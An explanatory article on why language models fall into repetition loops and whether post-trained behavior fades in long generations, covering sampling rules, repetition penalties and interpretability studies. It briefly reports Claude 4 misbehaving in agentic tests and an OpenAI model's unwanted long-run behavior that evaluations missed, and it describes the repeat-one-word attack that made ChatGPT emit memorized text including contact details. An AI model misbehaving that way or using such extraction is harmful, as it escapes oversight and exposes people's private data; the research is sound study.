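# Repetition loops, attention sinks and the breakdown of post-trained behavior in long generations

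## How a language model writes, and what post-training adds

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the models behind chat assistants in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict a huge collection of ordinary text. In the second, it learns from examples, preferences and rewards to behave as a helpful assistant. That behavior can fail when a model writes for a long time. Some models get stuck repeating a sentence, some break off a repetition and produce unrelated text, and some gradually stop acting as the assistant over a long conversation without repeating anything.

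One appealing explanation for all of these is that the effects of the second stage of training have faded and the model has gone back to behaving as it did before that stage. Judging this explanation requires knowing how a model produces text and what the second stage changes.

### One token at a time

The unit in which a model reads and writes is the token, a word or part of a word. As Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, the model predicts the next token from the text so far, adds that token to the text, and predicts again from the extended text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

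$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. Every token the model writes becomes input for all the later ones, and the procedure has no step for revising earlier tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, points out that the procedure also has no check for repetition across a paragraph.

Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, and a separate rule picks a token from the list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Temperature sampling draws at random, after making the list sharper or flatter. If $u_k$ is the raw score that the model gives to token $k$, then at temperature $t$ its probability is

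$$p_k=\frac{\exp(u_k/t)}{\sum_m \exp(u_m/t)}$$

so a temperature below 1 favors tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling drops the unlikely tokens altogether. It keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales them to sum to 1, and draws from that set. The table applies each rule to invented probabilities for the word after "She put the kettle on the".

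| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.50 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.526 |
| hob | 0.30 | 0 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| table | 0.15 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.158 |
| floor | 0.04 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| moon | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 |

"Stove" and "hob" have a combined probability of only 0.80, so top-p sampling also keeps "table" and excludes the rest. Top-p sampling is random only when no single token reaches the threshold. If "stove" alone had a probability of 0.93, it would be the only token left, and top-p sampling would make the same choice as greedy decoding.

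Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p sampling to avoid both repetitive and incoherent text. They generated passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text repeated one phrase, and each repetition made the next more likely. When they sampled from the full vocabulary, the text was incoherent. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very improbable, but together they have enough probability that one is drawn regularly, and the model must then continue from a stranger context than before. GPT-2 had no assistant training, so looping predates assistants. However, a loop in an assistant is not necessarily a return to the model's behavior before that training, since both kinds of model generate text by adding each token they produce to the context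 for the next.

### How earlier text reaches the next token

Most current language models are Transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Within each layer, attention brings information from other tokens into each vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately.

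Attention works by scoring. From each hidden state the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all of them vectors. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{w\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_w/\sqrt{d})}$$

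The fraction on the right is the softmax function, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The sum is still 1 when no earlier token is relevant, and much of the weight then often goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text. This makes that token an attention sink.

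Each layer computes several of these averages in parallel, in units called attention heads. The largest models have hundreds or thousands of heads, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts the most recent token's hidden state into the list of probabilities for the next token. Barbero and colleagues stress that attention is the only part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens. An instruction at the top of a conversation can therefore affect the ten-thousandth token only through attention, either directly or through the tokens in between.

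### Base model and assistant

A base model has gone through only the first stage, pre-training, and it continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also repeat the question or add more questions or background, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. All of these are plausible ways for a web page containing a question to continue.

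Formatting alone can turn a base model into a rough assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an early method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's request, and the model wrote the Assistant's next turn. Marks, Lindsey and Olah see the Assistant as one of many characters that a base model can simulate, and think that later training selects and refines it.

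That later training is called post-training. *WildTrace* (2026) lists its usual forms: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers; direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones; and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model generates itself. The training text follows a chat format, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. Some apparent breakdowns are software errors in these markers. Raschka notes that a missing assistant-start marker or an incorrect end-of-turn token can leave a model writing both sides of a conversation indefinitely.

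Post-training gives a model trained dispositions, which are tendencies such as following instructions, keeping to the assistant character or declining some requests. By some measures, this is a small adjustment. Türkoğlu reports that post-training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, took about 65 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

Lin and colleagues measured the adjustment token by token. They had Llama-2-chat, an assistant model, answer 1,000 requests, then checked how its base model ranked each token in the answers. The assistant's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. Most of the differences were in stylistic and cautionary words, such as "However" and "sorry", and they became rarer as the answer went on. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge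 in Alignment* (2025) also reports that base and assistant models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens.

The more recent *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Predictions barely changed at more than 83 percent of positions under one training method and more than 98 percent under another. The changes were concentrated at the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed predictions throughout the response. When the team replaced a small share of the tokens that reinforcement learning had changed with the base model's choices, the gain in accuracy disappeared.

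Both Lin and colleagues and the Qwen team gave the base model text that the tuned model had written, so the two models' agreement late in an answer doesn't mean that post-training stops having an effect after a paragraph. A base model with three paragraphs of courteous answer in its context will probably predict a fourth. The late agreement suggests that the answer so far carries much of the assistant's manner. If that text turns into something else, such as forty copies of one sentence, only the parameters that post-training changed can maintain that manner.

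### Contexts that training did not cover

Post-training adjusts a model's parameters on particular texts, and what the model learns tends to generalize best to contexts that resemble them. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a case in which post-training had failed to generalize. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its training for helpful, honest and harmless behavior consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools as an agent. The model misbehaved in test scenarios that involved agents. Anthropic now attributes this largely to the gap in training, which it says left the model "reverting to its pretraining prior".

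As a generation gets longer, its context can become less like the text the model was trained on, even if the task stays the same. During pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote. When it generates, it predicts from its own earlier output, including any flaws. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd token may make the context slightly unfamiliar, which may make another odd token more likely, so the errors may compound.

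Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put bounds on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token on contexts from the training distribution, and $T$ the length of the output. The total error $R$ in free generation then lies between two extremes:

$$T\epsilon\le R\le T^2\epsilon$$

The range runs from errors that do not affect each other to errors that each make the following ones worse. In tests with a small GPT-2 model and outputs of up to 512 tokens, error growth was close to the quadratic limit. Greedy decoding produced 61 percent more error than the no-accumulation case, and sampling at temperature 1 produced 39 percent more. The reference for correct prediction was another GPT-2 model, so these figures measure divergence from that model, not necessarily mistakes a reader would notice. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) also shows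 that the gap between training and generation widens with length in models that handle both images and text.

However, experiments in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that language models partly recover from a flawed context, and that the loss in quality was limited and did not grow as the flawed text got longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a popular argument that decay is inevitable, which holds that if each token has an error probability $e$, a text of $n$ tokens is free of error with probability $(1-e)^n$. The paper argues that this formula is accurate only when errors are independent, which they are not when a model can attend to its own earlier output. At one error per thousand tokens, the formula gives only about a 0.015 percent chance that a text of 8,793 tokens is free of error. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, averaged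 that length on a set of competition problems and solved 61.8 percent of them, according to figures in Türkoğlu. Either its errors were much rarer than one per thousand tokens or many of them did no lasting harm.

The content of the accumulated text, then, may matter more than its length alone. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the two effects separately. They gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked them, turn after turn, to look up a word and add its value to a running sum. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but whole-run accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the initial group. The researchers then rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still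 almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they did worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 42 percent after a single earlier mistake in the context, and that most wrong answers copied a mistake already there.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not condition on their errors in this way, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may orient a model toward succeeding at the task rather than merely continuing the text, and the software removes old reasoning from the context between turns. These results cover arithmetic and test questions and do not measure whether courtesy or caution erodes in the same way. However, the proposed cause, a pull toward the most likely continuation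 of the context, is not specific to arithmetic.

### Three kinds of long generation

When a long output is a single answer, such as a story or a report, the prompt stays fixed and the model writes everything after it, so its own text makes up a larger share of the context with every token. Nobody intervenes until the model ends its turn or reaches a length limit.

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, is also one uninterrupted stretch, but developers train it differently. Reinforcement learning often rewards the final result and puts few constraints on the reasoning that leads to it. Traces can be very long. On the competition problems above, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o, which answered without a separate trace, averaged 711 tokens in total.

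In a conversation or an agent run, user messages or tool results come between the model's own passages, and each new turn adds chat markers. This outside text can bring a model back to its task or distract it, and an early error stays in the transcript. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in conversation did not recover. Short tests can miss problems that occur in long runs. In July 2026 OpenAI described unwanted behavior, seen in internal use, by a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations had not caught the behavior, and OpenAI paused access until it had written new tests and strengthened the safeguards.

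### Three accounts of breakdown

The simplest explanation is that the model returns to base-model behavior, and Anthropic explains the Claude 4 results this way. This is hard to test because a base model has no single style and continues whatever text it receives, so unrelated or ugly output is weak evidence. A proper test would give the base model the same long text and check whether its predictions match those of the failing assistant. Even a match is ambiguous if the two models would have agreed at that point without any breakdown, as they do through most of an ordinary answer.

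The model may instead enter a state typical of neither the base model nor the assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest something like this for the near-gibberish strings that can make an assistant comply with harmful requests. They think these strings exploit faults in the underlying network, so the model still simulates the Assistant but does it badly. They compare this to intoxicating the author of a story. If a long output can have the same effect, the hidden states should look abnormal, and the base model should also malfunction on the same text.

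The disposition may instead fade gradually, without a loop or a sudden break. Persona drift, a slow movement away from the assistant character over a conversation, is the obvious candidate. Showing that the change was gradual requires repeated measurements during the conversation, because a single check at the end can't distinguish it from a sudden change. The model's final behavior also needs checking, because a model that no longer sounds like the Assistant may be competently playing another character.

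## A repeated sentence: how a loop feeds itself and when it can end

A repetition loop is a state in which a model writes the same span again and again. To measure how often this happens, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 passages from the openings of web pages. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies in a row of a phrase of two or more tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66 percent of passages ended this way, compared with 0.36 percent under top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and 0.28 percent of human text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at temperature 0.7 still gave 8.86 percent, because settings that remove most of the alternatives come close to greedy decoding.

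Human text is also much less predictable than a loop. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, was 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for greedy output. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most probable text is rarely what a person would write. They doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

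### Each copy makes the next more likely

In tests, a phrase became more probable with each repetition, whatever its length and even when it was a random string. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this rise systematically. Its example compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", and then after more copies of the sentence. The model had 750 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia articles. The test set contained 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, each repeated 100 times.

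When a sentence had already appeared once, more than 90 percent of its tokens became more probable. With further copies, the average token probability kept rising and then leveled off. Xu and colleagues call this rise self-reinforcement. Random strings showed the same pattern, but sentences with a higher initial probability rose faster and reached a higher ceiling. Greedy decoding picks likely tokens, so a model's greedy output is especially prone to repetition.

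Only 0.02 percent of sentences in the model's training data repeated the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to copy whatever followed a phrase the first time when that phrase appears again. This is useful in ordinary documents because names and set phrases recur.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to eleven instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times and reported the log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the probability of the token that continues the loop. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies, then kept rising slowly for most models. After 200 copies, the median ranged from about 6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 18 for Gemma-2-9B. The chance of any other token is about 1 in 400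 at a log-odds of 6 and about 1 in 66 million at 18.

Self-reinforcement therefore occurs both in models without assistant training and in assistants. The studies show that an assistant can loop without first losing its post-training, since it tends to copy even in its normal state. Neither study compared an assistant with its own base model on the same repeated text, so they don't show whether post-training weakens or strengthens self-reinforcement.

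### Entering a loop and staying in it

Changing two tokens can be enough to prevent a loop. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, generated 1,000 continuations with a Llama model and found the point where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens of the loop with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, then let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 5.9 to 0.7 percent under top-p sampling and from 26.6 to 10.8 percent under greedy decoding. Some of the drop under top-p sampling may come from drawing at random a second time. Greedy decoding has no randomness, so the drop there must come from the changed tokens.

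Once a loop has started, its length depends on how likely the model is to stay in it at each step. Lee and colleagues bound the chance of a badly looping text by $R\,\rho^{\ell}$, where $R$ is the chance of entering a loop, $\rho$ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more step, and $\ell$ is the number of steps the loop must last. Halving $R$ halves the bound. When $\ell=100$, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the bound by almost two thirds, because $\rho^{\ell}$ falls from about 0.37 to about 0.13. They mainly study pruning, the removal of parts of a network to save memory, which made loops much more common. Even after further training, pruned models looped in 12 to 15 percent of sampled texts and about 63 percent of greedy ones.

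Chen and Wang assume a loop has started and ask when it can end. While the loop continues, the context consists of the original text, then $n$ copies of the span, then part of the next copy. A researcher can therefore write out this text, pass it through the model once, and read off the probability of every loop token without waiting for a loop to happen.

Let the span have $L$ tokens, and let $q_{n,l}$ be the probability that the sampling rule picks its $l$-th token after $n$ complete copies. The probability of one more complete copy is the product over the span:

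$$Q_n=\prod_{l=1}^{L}q_{n,l}$$

If there are already $k$ copies, the probability of at least $m$ more is the product of these products:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies})=Q_k\,Q_{k+1}\cdots Q_{k+m-1}$$

This follows from the chain rule of probability and holds for any sampling rule. The formula gave 0.786, and loops simulated with real sampling gave 0.789.

If each token in a ten-token span has a probability of 0.99, then $Q=0.99^{10}\approx0.90$. If $Q$ stays constant, the expected number of further copies is $Q/(1-Q)$, or about 9.5. With a probability of 0.999 per token, the expected number is about 99. The table adds a third case and the chance that the loop fills another 3,000 tokens.

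| Probability per token | Q for ten tokens | Expected further copies | Chance of filling 3,000 tokens, pure sampling | Same chance, top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 9.5 | less than 1 in a trillion | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 99 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 999 | 0.74 | 1 |

Pure sampling, which draws from the full list of probabilities, never makes a loop certain to continue, because the softmax function gives every token some probability. But self-reinforcement changes $Q$ as the loop repeats, and if the chance of leaving shrinks fast enough, the loop has a positive chance of lasting forever. Suppose the chance of leaving at copy $n$ is $1/n$, starting from the second copy. The chance of still looping after copy $N$ is then $1/N$, which goes to zero. If the chance of leaving is $1/n^2$ instead, the chance of never leaving is one half. In the measurements, the median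 chance of leaving per copy after 200 copies ranged from about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B.

### How top-p sampling removes the exit

The last column of the table is 1 throughout because a token that reaches the top-p threshold is the only one left in the draw. If that is the loop token, the position is locked and the loop must continue there. For any threshold above one half, this happens exactly when

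$$q\ge p$$

where $q$ is now the model's own probability, before the rule acts. A loop in which every position stays locked is a locked loop, and it continues until the software stops it. In terms of Lee and colleagues' analysis, the escape mass, the probability of leaving tokens within the top-p set, has fallen to zero.

A loop can still end if even one position in the repeated sentence is below the threshold. In all eleven models, the median token was above the threshold from the first repetition, but half of the sentences were locked at every position only after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the tested spans were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under pure sampling.

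Greedy decoding locks a position as soon as the loop token is the most likely one. Min-p sampling, which drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, locks a position once the second most likely token falls below that threshold. Temperature matters if the software applies it before truncation, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does by default. At a temperature of 0.7, a raw probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position under top-p sampling with p = 0.9. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on local machines, truncates first by default, so temperature doesn't affect locking there.

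A locked loop is poor evidence about a model's trained dispositions. Suppose the loop token has a probability of 0.93 and the token that ends the assistant's turn has 0.05. Pure sampling would eventually pick the end token, but top-p sampling with p = 0.9 never can, because it keeps only the loop token. The text would look the same if the model had no tendency left to stop. The probabilities before truncation show whether that tendency has survived.

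Real loops can also last without locking. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B each write 360 pieces of structured text, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per piece. Under the developers' recommended settings, which include top-p sampling and a temperature of 0.6, 59 of Qwen's outputs and 54 of Llama's looped until the limit. With truncation switched off and the temperature unchanged, no loop could lock, but 53 and 40 still reached the limit. At temperature 1 without truncation, the numbers fell to 24 and 0. For these two models, the low temperature did more than truncation to keep loops going. Switching off truncation makes an exit possible, but an exit with a tiny probability is unlikely to happen within 3,000 tokens.

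### Penalties that stop growing

The usual remedy is to lower the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. Subtracting a penalty $d$ from a token's score divides its odds against unpenalized rivals by $e^d$. At p = 0.9, a loop token locks at odds of 9 to 1. With a penalty of 1, it needs odds of about 24.5 to 1 before the penalty to have 9 to 1 left afterward, which is a probability of 0.961. Penalties of 2 and 3 raise the threshold to 0.985 and 0.9945. Self-reinforcement often carries the loop token past these values too. If the penalty has a fixed maximum $D$, locking is certain at every position where

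$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\ge\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+D$$

A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has occurred, so repetition can't increase it further. A frequency penalty grows with each occurrence, but many programs count only recent text, which limits the penalty. By default, llama.cpp counts the last 64 tokens, so a token can be penalized for at most 64 occurrences. The common multiplicative penalty divides the positive scores of repeated tokens and multiplies the negative ones. Its strength therefore depends on where zero falls among the model's scores, even though adding a constant to all of them would leave the unpenalized probabilities unchanged.

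In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77 to 100 percent of spans locked, and a frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens left 56 to 99 percent locked. In the eleventh, Gemma-2-2B, the two penalties left 19 and 15 percent locked.

Chen and Wang prove that a growing penalty is certain to end the loop eventually if $d$ outgrows $\ln(q/r)$, where $r$ is the combined probability of tokens new to the text. Only new tokens count because the penalty also lowers the scores of rivals that have appeared before. A frequency penalty over the whole context meets this condition as long as $r$ does not shrink toward zero. In the tests, it left no span locked at the end, although some locks still formed as late as the 86th repetition. It also penalizes every common word a long text needs. With a strength of 0.1 and a window of 4,096 tokens, it reduced the share of requested items in Llama-3.1-8B's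 structured outputs from 66.1 to 43.3 percent.

### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. For each candidate token, it finds the longest stretch at the end of the text that also occurred earlier and was followed there by the same candidate. If the stretch has $M$ tokens, the penalty is

$$d=\lambda\,b^{M-a}\quad\text{when } M\ge a$$

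and zero otherwise. With the default values $\lambda=0.8$, $b=1.75$ and $a=2$, a match of two tokens costs the candidate 0.8 and a match of ten costs it about 70. Documents also repeat themselves legitimately, for example in speaker names and list markers. DRY therefore has sequence breakers: newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match cannot extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves.

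DRY was already in wide use when Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) published a controlled evaluation in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. They measured how often a new token extended a copied stretch of at least four tokens. In 16,566 outputs from three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced this rate by 47 percent, from 0.124 to 0.065 of all steps. A placebo that disturbed the scores equally often, but without matching sequences, left the rate at 0.121, so the reduction comes from the matching itself. DRY also roughly halved the rate in compressed versions of Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. These larger models looped less to begin with, but they still looped, which fits Holtzman and colleagues' doubt about scale.

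Chen and Wang found that the breakers also limit the penalty. Let $g$ be the longest run of tokens without a breaker in the repeated span. The last token of that run has at most $g-1$ tokens before it that can count toward a match, so the penalty cannot exceed $\lambda b^{g-1-a}$. The penalty on a short line of dialogue is therefore no larger after five hundred copies than after the first few.

They tested this on 40 sentences per model, inserting a colon after every $g$ tokens. The table gives the ceiling, the probability at which locking becomes certain despite it, and, of the spans locked under top-p sampling alone, the share that DRY failed to unlock.

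| Tokens between colons (g) | Largest DRY penalty | Locking certain from a probability of | Spans still locked under DRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.952 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.973 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.29 | 0.9985 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.9999998 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 123 | practically 1 | 0% |

DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans when the inserted punctuation mark was a semicolon, which is not a breaker. The two sets of sentences differed only in that mark, which is strong evidence that the breakers cause the failure.

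The blind spot matters because these models looped most in structured text, which is full of breakers. The prompts asked for either prose or structured output, such as JSON records, tables, logs and dialogue. A loop meant at least five consecutive copies of a span of four or more tokens, covering at least 60 tokens in all. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose outputs and 21 percent of its structured ones, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7 percent of its prose outputs and 16 percent of its structured ones. For three further models, the structured rate ranged from 1 percent for Gemma-2-9B to 34 percent for Phi-4-mini. Across six models, 199 loops survived DRY, and every one had a breaker-free run of seven tokens or fewer. DRY also produced a few loops of this kind. In four of the test runs, the number of loops with breaker-free runs of up to five tokens rose from 70 to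 83, as some outputs that DRY had pushed out of one loop ended up in another with more breakers.

### Counting copies, and what it costs

Removing the breakers would close the blind spot. In Chen and Wang's tests, this eliminated loops but roughly halved the share of JSON outputs that software could read. They propose counting copies instead. Their count term finds earlier places where the same 24 tokens, breakers included, preceded the same candidate. The penalty is 0.8 at the second such place and triples with each further one, reaching 21.6 at the fifth and 64.8 at the sixth. The largest penalty that any measured loop could withstand was 37.6, so six counted copies are enough to break all of them.

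They tested the count term both as an addition to DRY (a combination they call DRY-C) and as a replacement for DRY's length-based penalty. The table covers 1,800 structured outputs from five models and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Sampling rule | Outputs with a loop | Outputs looping to the limit | MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 50.2% |
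| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 38.8% |
| DRY-C | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 39.4% |
| Count term only | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 49.2% |

DRY lowered these two models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 14.2 and 11.4 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the drops were 2.5 and 5.1 points. DRY penalizes any token that would extend a repeated sequence to three tokens or more, and derivations constantly reuse expressions. In one case, Qwen3-4B derived the product (a+5)(b+2) and then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its answer. It hit the token limit on 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems that it got wrong only with DRY.

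Weidmann and colleagues had found no such drop in accuracy on GSM8K, where Llama-3-70B scored 92.1 percent without DRY and 92.0 percent with it. That model is much larger than Qwen3-4B, and they let DRY match only against the last 1,024 tokens. When Chen and Wang used the same range, Qwen3-4B regained 5 points on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 points below the default. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from model size and problem difficulty, but neither team tested a large model on the harder problems.

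All of these penalties interfere with repetition that the user wants. When prompts asked for a text to be repeated several times word for word, success fell from above 90 percent to about 10 percent under both DRY and DRY-C. In some tasks that required the same fixed note in every record, models under DRY inserted extra spaces into later copies, which broke the match and made the answer wrong. With the count term alone, the models regained about half of the copying ability they had lost under DRY.

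An output that leaves its loop may also not return to the task. DRY-C ended every loop before the limit, but the share of requested items in the output rose only from 34.0 to 38.2 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 66.1 to 73.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with DRY, DRY-C made repetitive outputs rarer overall, but it slightly increased the share of outputs with no exact loop where most lines closely resembled earlier ones. Chen and Wang recommend DRY-C for long lists and the count term alone for reasoning and copying.

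### More than one mechanism inside the network

Sampling rules act on the final probabilities, so they don't explain why the network produces those probabilities. Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of the token that followed it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) presents evidence that induction heads are only part of the explanation.

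The experiments used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, none of which has assistant training. The 1.4-billion-parameter model received the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human sentences and continued each one with greedy decoding. It fell into repetition 82 percent of the time. For each loop, the model then received a new prompt containing the repeated span twice, without the text that had originally led to it. With this pattern to copy, it produced the same loop as it had from the natural text.

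The loops contained the same words in both cases, but the model gave them different probabilities. After natural text, the loop tokens had a high probability from the start, whereas in the copying setup the probability began low and rose sharply around the second repetition. Mahaut and Franzon also translated each attention head's output into a preference between the loop token and its strongest rival. After natural text, many heads each favored the loop token a little, while in the copying setup a few favored it strongly and some favored the rival. Two heads contributed in both cases, but after natural text they reached full strength only once two copies were in the context. A natural loop may therefore begin through one process and, after two copies, also use the copying mechanism.

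The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling. When the context held several copies, loops from the copying setup stayed close to their original wording even at high values of p. Natural loops changed more, often into a different repetition. The findings on head activity are only correlations with the prompts, since Mahaut and Franzon did not switch heads off to see whether the loop stopped. Results for the largest model are less certain because they ran it at reduced precision.

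In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They amplified these features one by one in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and labeled a feature a repetition feature if amplifying it made the output highly repetitive. Features that qualified on more than one set of questions tended to concern names, times and mathematics.

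In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying all of these features raised a repetition score on list-making questions from 0.25 to 0.66, while amplifying the same number of other features raised it only to 0.27. The rise to 0.66 was close to guaranteed, because Yao and colleagues had selected the features for having this effect. Turning the selected features off is a more informative test, and it lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.18. On ordinary questions, where the model already repeated little, turning them off barely changed the score, from 0.15 to 0.14.

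The score counts repeated single words, so a lower value does not necessarily mean fewer exact loops. Amplifying a feature for names could also fill a text with names even if that feature plays no part in loops that arise on their own. The experiments show that these features can influence repetition, but finding out whether they make a sentence more probable with each copy would require measuring them along a loop, as Mahaut and Franzon did with attention heads.

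## ChatGPT asked to repeat one word

A repeated sentence usually becomes more probable with each copy. A repeated single token can instead become less probable, and the model suddenly switches to unrelated text, which is called single-token divergence. In the best-known case, from 2023, researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model used in ChatGPT, to repeat one word indefinitely. It wrote the word several hundred times, then stopped repeating it and dropped its usual chat style.

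Milad Nasr, one of the researchers, came across the behavior by accident on July 11, 2023, while working on a different paper. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the team's account for general readers, the researchers did not understand its importance until July 31, when they found long passages of the unrelated text in a public training dataset. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, after waiting the customary 90 days.

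### What the model wrote after the repetition

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reports that the model often wrote nonsense after it stopped repeating the word. A small share of the outputs contained verbatim text from the web, including poems, passages from novels, code, legal boilerplate and real people's contact details. This copied text received most of the public attention. Sometimes the model merged two memorized texts, such as two software licenses.

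Because OpenAI has not published the model's training data, the team checked its output against a 9-terabyte collection of four public training datasets. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, appeared there verbatim. To choose this threshold, they looked for overlaps between the datasets and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

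The method misses any training text that is not in the collection. The team checked 494 outputs by hand and found matches on the web for 150 of them (about 30 percent), but only 70 had matches in the collection.

Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 unique memorized passages for about $200 in fees. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later put the number at 27,171. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000 characters. The model produced more than 93 percent of the passages only once.

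For comparison, the team measured how often models produce memorized text without any repetition. They gave base models random five-token snippets from Wikipedia to continue, and asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a snippet and then continue it. They also tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model OpenAI tuned to follow instructions but not to hold conversations.

| Model | Prompt | Output tokens in memorized passages |
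|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B (base) | Random snippet | 0.031% |
| Pythia-6.9B (base) | Random snippet | 0.548% |
| LLaMA-65B (base) | Random snippet | 0.789% |
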